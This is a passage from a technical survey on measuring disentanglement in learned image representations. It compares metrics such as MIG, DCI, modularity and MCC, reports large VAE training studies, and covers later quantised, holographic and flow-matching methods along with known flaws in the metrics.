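If a code has more active latents than factors, InfoM and InfoC can't both be perfect. A perfect InfoM requires each latent to follow only one factor, so at least two latents would share a factor, which rules out a perfect InfoC. Hsu and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out latents that hardly vary, and they give InfoM priority.

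The third InfoMEC score, InfoE, measures explicitness. It is the proportion by which the best linear model, given all the latents, reduces uncertainty about a factor. For continuous factors this equals R², the share of the factor's variance that a linear regression accounts for. Neither kind of matching raises InfoE, because a linear model can undo a rotation of the latents.

Latents are usually continuous, so all of these scores depend on how the experimenter estimates mutual information. Locatello and colleagues sort the values of each latent into 20 bins, using 10,000 images. Hsu and colleagues found that results vary greatly with the choice of bins, and instead use an estimator based on distances between neighbouring points. The scores also depend on whether the latents are the encoder's means or random draws from its distribution. Chen and colleagues defined MIG for draws, while Locatello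 and colleagues use means. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both and finds lower values for draws, because sampling adds noise.

### Scores from prediction and correlation

Kumar and colleagues proposed the SAP score (separated attribute predictability) in their DIP-VAE paper. It resembles MIG but uses predictive accuracy instead of mutual information. For each factor, a linear regression predicts the factor from one latent at a time, and each latent is scored by the regression's R². For categorical factors, such as shape, a classifier's accuracy replaces R². SAP is the difference between the best and second-best latents' scores, averaged over factors, so it is high when only one latent predicts each factor well.

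DCI trains one predictor per factor on the whole code, usually a set of decision trees or a lasso regression, which is a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero. The experimenter then extracts Rᵢⱼ, the importance of latent j for predicting factor i, and computes three scores:

- Disentanglement looks at how one latent's importance divides among the K factors. With pᵢⱼ as the share that goes to factor i, the latent's score is 1 + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ, which is 1 minus an entropy. A latent that matters for only one factor gets 1, and one that matters equally for all gets 0. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to more important latents.
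- Completeness applies the same formula to one factor's importance across all latents, with the number of latents as the base of the logarithm.
- Informativeness is how accurately the predictors recover the factors on new images.

DCI therefore covers both kinds of matching, but in separate numbers. Its entropy formula penalizes small impurities much more than modularity does, so DCI disentanglement and modularity scores can't be compared directly. If 80 percent of a latent's importance is for size and 20 percent for position, its disentanglement score is only 0.28. A latent whose mutual information is split the same way, like latent 2 in the example, has a modularity score of 0.94.

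Completeness also distinguishes degrees of duplication that MIG and SAP do not. In a code with eight latents, a factor that relies equally on two of them has a completeness of 0.67, and one that relies equally on four has 0.33. Carbonneau and colleagues tested exact copies of this kind. Completeness from decision trees was close to these values, while MIG and SAP were 0 in both cases. Completeness from a lasso was 1.0, because the regression used only one copy.

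An extension, *DCI-ES* (2022), also measures the size of the code and its explicitness, which is based on how powerful a predictor must be to recover the factors. Two codes may be equally informative even if a linear predictor can recover the factors from one while the other requires a large network.

Research on identifiability often uses the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the score that was above 0.95 for the iVAE. To calculate it, as Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, the experimenter computes the correlation between every factor and every latent, ignoring the sign. An algorithm then pairs each factor with a different latent so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and MCC is the average over these pairs. Suppose three latents have correlations of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9 with position and 0.1, 0.85 and 0 with size. The best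 matching pairs position with latent 1 and size with latent 2, so MCC is (0.95 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.90.

If there are as many latents as factors and the factors are independent, a perfect MCC requires a one-to-one match between latents and factors. If there are more latents than factors, the extra latents are left unmatched, so duplicates don't lower the score. A code that mixes factors can still score fairly high. For example, rotating two independent factors by 45 degrees gives an MCC of 0.71.

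MCC can use ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is highest for straight-line relationships, or rank (Spearman) correlation, which is highest for any relationship that always rises or always falls. Both detect that the size latent from the previous section is scrambled, while MIG and modularity would give it a perfect score.

### Which score fits a reader's needs

Whether 0.40 or 0.98 is the more appropriate score for the example code depends on how the code will be used. Someone who only wants to name the latents can call latents 1 and 3 "position" and latent 2 "size". The duplicate adds one extra label, which is still accurate. Modularity fits this use better than MIG, although it only slightly penalizes the 0.2 bits of position information in latent 2.

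The duplicate matters more to someone who wants to change the code and predict the new picture. If they change latent 1 and leave latent 3 alone, the decoder receives two conflicting positions, and they can't tell from the labels where it will draw the shape. MIG's low score is therefore justified for this use. The duplicate's importance for explaining a classifier falls somewhere in between. A rule about position may use latent 1, latent 3 or both, so it can be longer than necessary but still true.

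Ridgeway and Mozer argue that the definition of disentanglement should not require one latent per factor. They cite the case of angles, and also point out that a network may train more easily if it can store some information twice. But they say that this compactness makes a representation easier to interpret, so their argument is not a reason to ignore compactness when interpretability is the aim. Still, strictly requiring one latent per factor would reject codes that people may find quite readable. For example, in Carbonneau and colleagues' tests, a code that stored each angle as a cosine and a sine had a MIG of 0.

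The choice of metric can change which method looks best. Hsu and colleagues trained several models on Shapes3D with twice as many latents as factors, including their own method, QLAE, which restricts each latent to ten learned values. On InfoM, which measures how close each latent comes to encoding only one factor, QLAE scored 0.95 and β-TCVAE scored 0.61. On InfoC, which measures how close each factor comes to being encoded by only one latent, QLAE scored 0.55 and β-TCVAE scored 0.62. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the properties separately, and separately for each factor, because an average can hide a factor that the code represents badly. Joshi and colleagues show that even separate scores can mislead when the data or the code doesn't meet the metrics' assumptions.

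### Data without labelled factors

All of these scores need labelled factors, which real data seldom have. A dataset of face photographs may have labels for age and glasses but not for the direction of the light or the shape of the jaw. Researchers can still score a model on the labelled factors, but a latent that encodes both age and lighting can appear perfectly disentangled if lighting has no label. Do and Tran raise this objection to DCI and modularity.

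Do and Tran also propose scores that need no labels. One starts from the information about the image x that would be lost if the code had to do without latent i:

I(x; zᵢ | other latents) = I(x; all latents) − I(x; other latents)

This is near zero for a latent that is pure noise or an exact copy of another latent, and high for one that contributes information of its own. A plain average over latents would penalise a model for having unused ones. For example, a model with five useful latents and fifteen unused ones would score half as much as a model with the same five and five unused ones. Do and Tran therefore use either the average of the k highest values (SEPIN@k) or an average of all the values weighted by how informative each latent is (WSEPIN).

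Another of their scores, MISJED, tests pairs of latents for independence. Mutual information between the two latents would be the obvious measure, but it is lowest when at least one of them is pure noise. MISJED avoids this by using the encoder's means, z̄ᵢ and z̄ⱼ:

MISJED = H(zᵢ) + H(zⱼ) − H(z̄ᵢ, z̄ⱼ)

For latents with little noise, the means are almost the same as the latents, so MISJED is close to the latents' mutual information. For noisy latents, the means vary much less than the latents do, so the last term is small and MISJED is high. A low MISJED therefore requires latents that are both independent and informative.

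Neither WSEPIN nor MISJED can establish that the latents are the true factors. If the encoder adds equal noise to each latent, the earlier 45-degree rotation of size and brightness leaves both scores unchanged. Choosing between rotations without labels requires a further assumption, such as Zhu and colleagues' preference for latents with visually simple effects. Interactive reconstruction, in which people adjust latents to reproduce a target image, also works without labels but requires participants.

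Kim and Mnih suggest testing label-free scores against scores that use labels. If the two kinds agree on dSprites or Shapes3D, a researcher has some reason to trust the label-free score on other data. But the test requires data with known factors, and the agreement may not hold for ordinary photographs.

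## What large training experiments found

Researchers who introduce a training method usually compare it with older ones using their own choice of network, settings and datasets, so a higher score may have little to do with the new objective. In *A Sober Look*, Locatello and colleagues removed most of these differences in setup by training more than 14,000 models under the same conditions.

### Six methods under the same conditions

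The study covered β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. Five of its eight datasets were standard: dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D. The other three were harder versions of dSprites, with randomly coloured shapes, a noisy background, or backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*.

Each method ran at six regularisation strengths (for β-VAE, six values of β), with 50 random seeds per strength. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights. The total was 6 × 6 × 50 = 1,800 models per dataset, or 14,400 in all. Every model had ten latents and the same architecture, optimiser and batch size. Locatello and colleagues fixed the strengths in advance so that no method gained from extra tuning, though some methods might have done better at other strengths.

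No method consistently outperformed the others. Their scores overlapped heavily, and on Cars3D a lucky run at a poor setting often beat an unlucky run at a good one. In a regression, the choice of objective explained 37 percent of the variance in the scores on average, and objective and strength together explained 59 percent. The other 41 percent came from the random seed.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" concludes that regularization strength and random seed matter more than the training objective. Together they account for 63 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores, while the objective accounts for 37 percent. But strength adds only 22 points to what the objective explains, so on its own it seems to matter less than the objective.

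The large effect of the seed suggests that a VAE's built-in bias toward certain directions is often too weak to produce the same code from every starting point. Someone who trains a single β-VAE with published settings therefore can't assume that its latents are disentangled.

### Independent samples, correlated means

Most of the six methods try to make the latents independent. To check whether they succeed, Locatello and colleagues encoded 10,000 images with each model, fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the codes and computed its total correlation. This test detects only linear dependence, so a low value doesn't prove that the latents are independent.

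The researchers measured total correlation once for random draws from the encoder's distributions and once for the means, which people normally use as the representation. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the draws on every dataset but substantially raised that of the means. FactorVAE showed a milder version of the same effect. DIP-VAE-I kept the means uncorrelated, as expected, because it penalises their covariance directly. DIP-VAE-II did so on Shapes3D but not on dSprites or MPI3D.

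The two results are compatible because noise can hide a correlation. Suppose the draws of two latents each have variance 1. The mean contributes 0.9 of this variance in the first latent but only 0.01 in the second, and the rest is noise. If the means have a correlation of 0.9, their total correlation is 0.83 nats. The noise is independent, so it leaves the covariance at 0.085 but raises both variances to 1. The correlation between the draws is then only 0.085 and their total correlation is 0.004 nats, so a penalty on the total correlation of the draws would be close to zero.

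How much this matters depends on how the representation is used. The decoder receives almost pure noise from the second latent, so traversing that latent would probably change the output little, and a researcher could discard it. But if a score such as MIG is computed from the means, the second latent could count as a duplicate of the first.

Even a real fall in total correlation does not always improve separation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement in Difference*, tracked β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE during training on dSprites. Total correlation fell in all three, while MIG fluctuated and sometimes declined. Chen and colleagues found a link between lower total correlation and higher scores in averages over many runs, which is weak evidence about how scores change during any one run.

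### Picking out the good models

Variation between seeds would matter little if researchers could recognise a good model without knowing the factors. Locatello and colleagues tested whether they could do so using quantities that need no labels: reconstruction error, the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the complete VAE objective and the total correlation of the draws. Some of these correlated with some disentanglement scores, but they found no reliable pattern.

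They also tested whether good settings carry over from labelled data. In each trial, they randomly picked a seed, a metric and a dataset, then chose the method and strength with the highest score. They compared this choice with a random one on a different seed. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen setting matched or beat the random one.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
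|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Because ties count as successes, a random choice would succeed slightly more than 50 percent of the time. Choosing settings on one dataset and metric is therefore almost useless when both then change. Settings that worked well on dSprites also worked well on its coloured version, but not reliably on other images. The 81.9 percent success rate requires labels for the dataset the researcher wants to understand, which makes it less encouraging. The rate drops to 62.1 percent on the same dataset because the metrics disagree.

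In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) replied with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a way to select models without labels. It is based on the idea that disentangled models resemble one another more than entangled models do. If the VAE's preference for certain directions leads it to separate the factors, successful runs should find the same latents, apart from order and sign, while failed runs could find any mixture.

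To compare two models, UDR encodes the same images with both and measures how similar each latent of one is to each latent of the other. The result is a table of similarities R. For each informative latent, UDR takes the largest entry r in its row or column and computes

r² / (sum of the row or column)

The score for that pair of models is the average over informative latents, and a model's final score is the median over its comparisons. If both models store size and brightness in separate latents, in either order, each latent has one entry of 1 and one of 0, so the score is 1. If one model has rotated the two factors by 45 degrees, all four entries are 0.71 and the score is 0.71² / 1.41, or about 0.35.

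Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, which covered the same six methods at six strengths, with 50 seeds per setting, on each of dSprites, Shapes3D and Cars3D. On the first two datasets, UDR's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four metrics that use labels, or 0.60 when the comparison included models from all settings. The labelled metrics agreed with one another only slightly more, with an average correlation of 0.67. As few as five comparisons per model gave a usable ranking.

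This is a good result, but UDR measures how similar the representations from different runs are, and they could all contain the same error. Two models that mixed size and brightness through the same 45-degree rotation would score 1. This could happen because the directions a VAE tends to learn are not always the true factors. Duan and colleagues see some merit in not requiring one particular set of factors, because data can have several equally valid sets, such as different coordinate systems for colour. They also note that UDR can't identify a single good model among bad ones and often gives higher scores to models that learned only some of the factors.

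### A few labels

Researchers who can label a small number of images have better options. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D to test how much 100 or 1,000 labelled images help. A hundred images make up 0.01 percent of dSprites and 0.5 percent of Cars3D.

For 23,040 of the models, labels were used only to choose among them after training. MIG and DCI disentanglement, computed from 100 labelled images, ranked these models much as most of the metrics did when computed from 10,000. SAP was less reliable with 100 images because it has to train a classifier for each factor, and 100 images can't cover all 183 car models in Cars3D.

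For another 28,800 models, they used most of the labels in training and kept a tenth for selection. Let sᵢ be the value of factor i in a labelled image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let mᵢ be the mean of latent i, squeezed into the same range. The training objective gains the term

γ Σᵢ [ sᵢ log mᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) log(1 − mᵢ) ]

which is highest when each mᵢ equals sᵢ. Unlabelled images continue to train the model through the ordinary objective. With 100 labels, this approach beat selection alone in 70.5 percent of trials on a random metric and dataset. On SmallNORB, a network trained only on the labels did worse than either approach, so the unlabelled images were still contributing.

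The labels didn't have to be accurate. The researchers rounded each factor to at most five values, replaced 10 percent of the labels with random ones, or labelled only two of the factors. With 100 labels, training on them did better than using them only to select a model in 64.8 percent of trials with rounded labels and 67.5 percent with noisy ones. With two labelled factors, training did better in half the trials with 100 labels and 62.6 percent with 1,000. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely.

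Using labels in training also helps with interpretation in a way that selection alone does not. The researcher decides in advance which latent should represent size, so its intended meaning is already known. Because the targets are in order, training pushes the latent to rise steadily with size, which rules out the scrambled code that a disentanglement score can miss. However, this approach works only for factors that someone can already name and recognise in an image.

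### Training on correlated factors

All the experiments described so far sampled the factors independently, which favours methods that look for independent latents. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D in which two factors were correlated. They give the example of body height and foot length. Tall people usually have longer feet, but people can easily imagine one changing without the other.

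With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a pair of values a and b was proportional to

exp( −(a − b)² / 2w² )

A smaller w means a stronger correlation. At w = 0.2, a pair of values that differ by 0.4 is 14 percent as likely as a pair that match. On Shapes3D, the researchers correlated object size with orientation, so large objects almost never appeared at the low end of the angle range.

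When size and orientation were correlated, the six unsupervised methods typically stored them in two mixed latents. One changed size and orientation together, along the line of the correlation, and the other changed them in opposite directions. This is the sum-and-difference code again, with size and orientation in place of x and y. A score for how hard it is to separate the pair rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13 at w = 0.7 and 0.38 at w = 0.2. For uncorrelated pairs of factors in the same models, it was typically 0.09. The score rose much less on the other datasets, from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on MPI3D.

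Träuble and colleagues proved that the training objective favours latents that mix correlated factors. A VAE's prior treats the latents as independent. If large objects hardly ever appear at low angles in the data, a model with one latent for size and another for orientation would assign too much probability to that combination, and would fit the data less well than a model with mixed latents. Under the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, separated and mixed codes can both fit the data perfectly, but when the factors are correlated and the prior is independent, only a mixed code can.

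Both remedies they tried use extra information. In the first, they found the two mixed latents in a trained model and fitted a linear regression from them to the true factors. This lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labels and to 0.15 with 10,000. A linear correction can fail if the mixture involves more than two latents or if a factor has no natural order.

The second remedy was to train Ada-GVAE on unannotated pairs of images that differ in one factor. The resulting models were often perfectly disentangled, as measured by DCI, even when the factors were strongly correlated. The pairs had the same correlation, so when size changed within a pair, it usually changed only slightly, but these small changes were apparently enough to disentangle the factors.

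### A robot and a cube

Standard datasets are also visually simple. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, built a harder one from a simulated robot finger that moves a cube. Seven factors vary: three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. The finger can hide part of the cube. It can't pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations of factors are impossible. The dataset's million images cover about 0.065 percent of the possible combinations. Each image is twice the usual width and height. They also took 1,809 photographs of a real version of the scene.

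None of the models that used the network from the 14,000-model study captured all seven factors. The cube's rotation and the finger's lowest joint were the hardest to capture, probably because they change few pixels. Most models with a much larger network captured all seven, but the larger network did not produce disentangled codes on its own.

They trained 1,080 β-VAEs with this larger network, half on single images and half on pairs that differed in one factor. The models trained on single images learned entangled codes. Of the models trained on pairs, 29 percent had DCI disentanglement above 0.99. Training on pairs also let researchers choose among models without labels, because those with better reconstructions and a higher VAE objective tended to be better disentangled.

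This is some of the best evidence that a VAE can recover factors in a complicated scene, but it depended on half a million image pairs that differ in exactly one factor, which would be hard to get outside a simulator or a laboratory. When encoders trained on simulated images were applied to the real photographs, more disentangled codes were hardly better than entangled ones for predicting the factors.

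Transfer between synthetic datasets seems easier. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) found that codes learned on one synthetic set largely kept their structure on another, especially if the two shared factors. Colour, which was a new factor in the second set, was harder to predict. Further training helped more when the predictor could use the whole code than when it had only a reduced one, which suggests that colour was spread over several latents.

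### Codes with a limited set of values

Later unsupervised methods have changed the form of the code instead of adding another penalty on dependence. QLAE, from Hsu and colleagues, gives each latent its own codebook, a list of the few learned numbers it can take. *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024) contrasts this with the older VQ-VAE, which picks whole vectors from one shared codebook. If a QLAE latent's values are −0.8, 0.3 and 1.1 and the encoder outputs 0.4, the decoder receives 0.3, the nearest value. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient to the encoder as if no rounding had taken place.

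With so few values per latent, the network has to reuse the same values across images, which encourages it to use each one consistently. Separate codebooks matter for this. On one of Hsu and colleagues' datasets, QLAE scored 0.71 on InfoM (one factor per latent), while a version in which all latents shared a codebook scored 0.59. QLAE scored 0.65 without weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, and an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.39. β-TCVAE was close behind QLAE on InfoM at 0.66, and well ahead on InfoC (one latent per factor), at 0.71 to QLAE's 0.44.

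*Tripod* (2024) combines three biases: it limits the values that latents can take, penalizes dependence between latents, and penalizes latents that alter one another's effect on the image. It averaged 0.78 for InfoM, 0.59 for InfoC and 0.90 for InfoE (explicitness) across four image benchmarks. Versions with only two of the three biases did worse, as did a simple combination of earlier implementations of all three. This suggests that the biases complement one another and that implementation details matter.

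Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, replace single numbers with long vectors. Their code has m slots. Each slot has a fixed random vector sᵢ, which acts as its address, and a value vector vᵢ from a learned codebook. The model combines each address with its value and adds up the results:

z = s₁ ⊗ v₁ + s₂ ⊗ v₂ + … + sₘ ⊗ vₘ

The symbol ⊗ stands for circular convolution, which mixes two vectors into a third of the same length. The encoder outputs z, and the model applies an approximate inverse of each slot's address to z to get that slot's value plus noise from the other slots. A small network removes some of the noise, and the model replaces the result with the nearest codebook vector. The decoder then generates the image from the rebuilt sum.

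Every added slot makes the others noisier. For vectors of length d, the signal in each slot is only 1/m as strong as the noise, and the total information that the slots can carry is at most

(md / 2) ln(1 + 1/m)

nats, which approaches d/2 as m grows. Beyond a certain point, more slots just divide the same capacity more finely.

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also prove that, for a given image, the noisy values from different slots become nearly independent as the vectors get longer. They say this partly explains why the method separates factors, but the explanation is weak because the proof concerns the noise, not what the encoder puts in the slots. An encoder could store the sum of two factors in one slot and their difference in another, and the noise would be just as independent. They leave a formal link to identifiability for future work.

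Over five seeds and four datasets (Shapes3D, MPI3D, and NVIDIA's rendered datasets Falcor3D and Isaac3D), the method averaged 0.68 for InfoM, against 0.65 for QLAE, and 0.54 for InfoC, against 0.51 for β-TCVAE. These gains are small, and QLAE had the higher InfoM on MPI3D, 0.56 to 0.51. The comparison left out *Tripod*, whose published averages are higher on all three InfoMEC scores.

### Diffusion and flow matching

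The largest recent gains have come from replacing the VAE's decoder with a stronger image generator. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods. Most use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. An encoder summarises the image as separate units, which then guide the generator. EncDiff, for example, uses cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture use different units.

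Chi and colleagues use flow matching, which learns a direct path from noise to data. A pretrained network first compresses the image to z₁. Training draws random noise z₀ and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

The generator receives zₜ and learns to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀, the direction and distance from the noise to the image. It generates a new image by starting from noise and following its predicted velocities.

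This objective does not separate factors by itself. The encoder describes each image with 20 vectors, called tokens, and the model divides the predicted velocity at every location among them. An added penalty discourages different tokens from accounting for the same parts of the velocity. The penalty is the average squared cosine of the angle between the tokens' contributions, which is zero when the contributions are perpendicular.

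The table gives their results for DCI disentanglement. DAVA is a later VAE-based method, and the four below it are diffusion methods.

| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| DAVA | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| DisDiff | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| FDAE | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| EncDiff | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| DyGA | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Flow matching | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

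Most of the improvement on Shapes3D and MPI3D came with the diffusion methods, and flow matching added a little more. In Chi and colleagues' model, the link between the tokens and the generator mattered more than the penalty. Without the penalty, the MPI3D score fell from 0.71 to 0.64. When they replaced cross-attention with a mechanism that doesn't let each location attend to individual tokens, the score fell to 0.44.

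These scores don't mean quite the same thing as a VAE's. A token is a vector, so Chi and colleagues reduce high-dimensional codes by principal component analysis before scoring them. A person can't slide a token from low to high as in a latent traversal, but can swap it for the token from another image. In the published examples, this usually changes one property, such as wall colour or object shape. Holographic slots can't be slid from low to high either. Swapping shows which property a unit controls, but doesn't give a simple rule for predicting the effect of a new value.

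### Comparing scores across papers

Progress since 2018 can't be read directly from these numbers because results for the same method vary too much between papers. For β-TCVAE on Shapes3D, Chi and colleagues give a DCI disentanglement of 0.61, Velasquez Olivera and colleagues 0.40, and Zhang and colleagues 0.37. QLAE's InfoM on the same images was 0.95 in its own paper and 0.77 in the holographic one, which used fewer latents per factor. These differences are larger than many of the gains that papers report for new methods. Variation between papers could explain a lead of 0.03, but probably not the jump from VAEs to the best diffusion methods on MPI3D.

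None of these later methods uses factor labels in its training objective, but labels can still be used to choose a method's settings. Zhang and colleagues trained a GAN so that changes to different latents produce clearly different changes in the image. They chose the settings for competing methods by their disentanglement scores, which require labels. Their own method had the highest MIG on both dSprites (0.66) and Shapes3D (0.63), but they tried only those two datasets.

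Most of the evidence still comes from synthetic images or objects in a controlled laboratory scene. An exception is Chi and colleagues' test on CelebA's celebrity photographs. They measured how far the best part of the code beat the second best at predicting each labelled attribute. Flow matching generated the most realistic images of the methods tested and scored 0.91 on this measure, about the same as DyGA and far above FactorVAE's 0.14. But this score, too, can't detect whether a part of the code also encodes something unlabelled.

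## How far the metrics can be trusted

Comparing training methods by their scores makes sense only if a higher score means a better-separated code. If several scores measure the same thing, they should at least rank models in the same order. Locatello and colleagues checked this on their 14,000 models. Most scores agreed well on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but only mildly on the other datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores gave especially similar rankings, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement. Modularity was the clear exception, and the interventional robustness score (IRS) agreed only partly with the rest.

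The match between MIG and DCI disentanglement is odd, because MIG rewards one latent per factor and DCI disentanglement rewards one factor per latent. MIG should agree better with SAP, which rewards the same property. To find out why it didn't, Locatello and colleagues separated two steps that these scores share. The first step estimates a table of how strongly each latent relates to each factor, and the second turns that table into one number. When they computed every score from the same table, MIG agreed closely with SAP and DCI completeness, and less with DCI disentanglement. The rankings therefore depend on how the table is estimated as well as on how each score is defined. For one well-separated Shapes3D model, object colour and size appeared to be the most entangled factors when the table was estimated with decision trees, but orientation and wall colour did when it was estimated with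 mutual information.

Two other Shapes3D models, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, have traversals that look about equally well separated, but MIG and DCI disentanglement rank them in opposite orders. The FactorVAE scores 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, while the DIP-VAE-I scores 0.33 and 0.94. Judging by eye, Locatello and colleagues slightly prefer the DIP-VAE-I, because one of the FactorVAE's latents doesn't keep the object's shape quite constant. Duplicate latents would explain the reversal, since DIP-VAE-I pushes all ten latents to carry information about only six factors, and of these two scores only MIG penalises duplicates.

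Carbonneau and colleagues found the same problem in model tuning. They trained 36 β-VAEs on each of two datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB, varying β and the number of latents, then ranked the models by each score. Some pairs of rankings agreed only weakly, and others were negatively correlated. This disagreement can't show which score is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how a trained network has mixed the factors. Researchers have therefore also tested the scores on codes they designed themselves.

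### Codes with known flaws

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, looked for small codes that metrics score wrongly. In one example with eleven factors and eleven latents, 80 percent of each latent's importance is for one factor and 2 percent is for each of the other ten. Most people would call this a good code, but its DCI disentanglement is only 0.6. If the remaining 20 percent all went to a single other factor, the score would rise to 0.79, even though naming the latent after its main factor would then be more misleading.

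DCI disentanglement can also score a code too highly, because it weights latents by their importance. Suppose a code has two latents. One follows its factor perfectly, and the other has a tenth as much importance, split 90 to 10 between the two factors. The second latent scores only 0.53, but its weight is so low that the code still scores 0.957. Of the five metrics that Sepliarskaia and colleagues examined, only MIG passed both of their tests, giving high scores to good codes and low scores to bad ones. However, they tested MIG only for the property it is meant to reward, and a code that packs every factor into a single latent has that property.

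Carbonneau and colleagues tested the metrics on codes with one flaw at a time. In one test, they gradually replaced a perfect code for eight factors with random numbers. With a lasso regression, DCI disentanglement and completeness stayed above 0.3 even for pure noise. The regression's weights were tiny, but both scores depend on how unevenly the weights are spread across latents and factors, and by chance a few weights were larger than the rest. Modularity was also too high for noise, because it divides by each latent's largest mutual information with any factor, however small that is. In another test, they made each latent a mixture of two factors, and the BetaVAE score was still perfect when the mixture was half and half.

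They also scored a perfect code while withholding the labels for some of its factors. Its Modularity and IRS scores fell, although the code hadn't changed. Missing labels can therefore make a good code look bad, as well as hide a mixture of factors.

Metrics can also miss information that several latents hold jointly but none holds alone. Suppose one latent records whether a shape is large, and two others look random but differ from each other exactly when the shape is large. Each of these two has zero mutual information with size, so MIG finds no runner-up to the first latent and gives size a perfect score. Yet deleting the first latent would not remove size from the code, because the other two together still determine it. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, use a code like this to argue for a knockout test. The test matches each factor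 to its own latent, removes that latent, and measures how much worse a small network becomes at predicting the factor from the rest.

For β-VAEs trained on Shapes3D, the network predicted the factors with 99.8 percent accuracy from the whole code, and removing the matched latent lowered accuracy by only 8 points. The matched latent alone scored just 20 percent after a correction for chance, which suggests that much of the information was spread over several latents. The small drop would not be enough to show this, because it could also occur if other latents simply duplicated the matched one.

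Mahon and colleagues tested which scores predict whether a classifier can recognise combinations of shape and size that were absent from training. Across three datasets, the correlation with the classifier's accuracy was 0.85 for their single-latent accuracy, 0.57 for MIG, 0.46 for DCI disentanglement and 0.11 for IRS. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the classifier's accuracy was near chance on two of the datasets. On Shapes3D alone, the correlation was 0.80 for MIG and 0.82 for DCI completeness, close to the 0.85 for single-latent accuracy.

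### Correlated factors

Joshi and colleagues reported the most systematic tests with hand-built codes in February 2026. They drew factor values at random, usually 1,000 samples of five factors, and computed the latents from them with a fixed formula. They trained no network, so any wrong score comes from the metric. They concentrated on MCC, DCI disentanglement and the R² of a regression on the whole code. MCC matters most in practice, since 25 of the 62 conference papers they reviewed on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning relied on it, compared with nine on R² and two on DCI.

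A two-factor version of one of their examples shows how correlated factors mislead MCC. Let size s and brightness b have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the latents be

z₁ = s + εb,  z₂ = εs + b

with ε between 0 and 1. Each latent mixes both factors, and the amount of mixing depends only on ε. The best matching pairs z₁ with size and z₂ with brightness, which gives

MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

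For ε = 0.5, MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if their correlation ρ is 0.9. MCC approaches 1 as ρ does, because size and brightness become almost the same variable and any mixture of them correlates strongly with both. But changing only the size would still change both latents, just as it would with independent factors.

This error is especially serious because VAEs tend to mix correlated factors, as Träuble and colleagues found. MCC scores are therefore most inflated in the cases where training is most likely to fail.

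Other scores fail in different ways. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, DCI disentanglement distinguished mixed codes from separated ones, but it fell to nearly zero for even moderate mixing, so it could hardly distinguish a mildly mixed code from a useless one. MIG penalised perfect codes, falling from about 0.8 to 0.2 with five or more factors as the correlation between them rose to 0.99. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors because it is stable, but like InfoE it measures only whether the factors can be recovered, not whether each latent has one meaning.

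### Missing factors and extra latents

MCC also does not penalize missing factors. If a code stores one of ten factors perfectly and drops the other nine, its MCC is 1.0, because the average includes only the matched pair.

Joshi and colleagues prove that, given unlimited samples, the DCI disentanglement score stays at 1 when factors are missing, but in their experiment it fell steadily as they removed independent factors. The proof assumes that all latents have zero importance for a missing factor. Tree-based predictors often rescale importances to add up to one for each factor, even when they predict that factor poorly, which may be why the measured score fell. DCI informativeness should fall with or without this rescaling, so a paper that reports all three DCI scores is harder to misread.

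A code can leave out a factor without losing information if the factors it stores determine the missing one. In an electrical circuit, for example, voltage is the product of current and resistance, so a code that stores current and resistance also determines the voltage. None of the scores tested distinguished this harmless omission from the loss of an independent factor.

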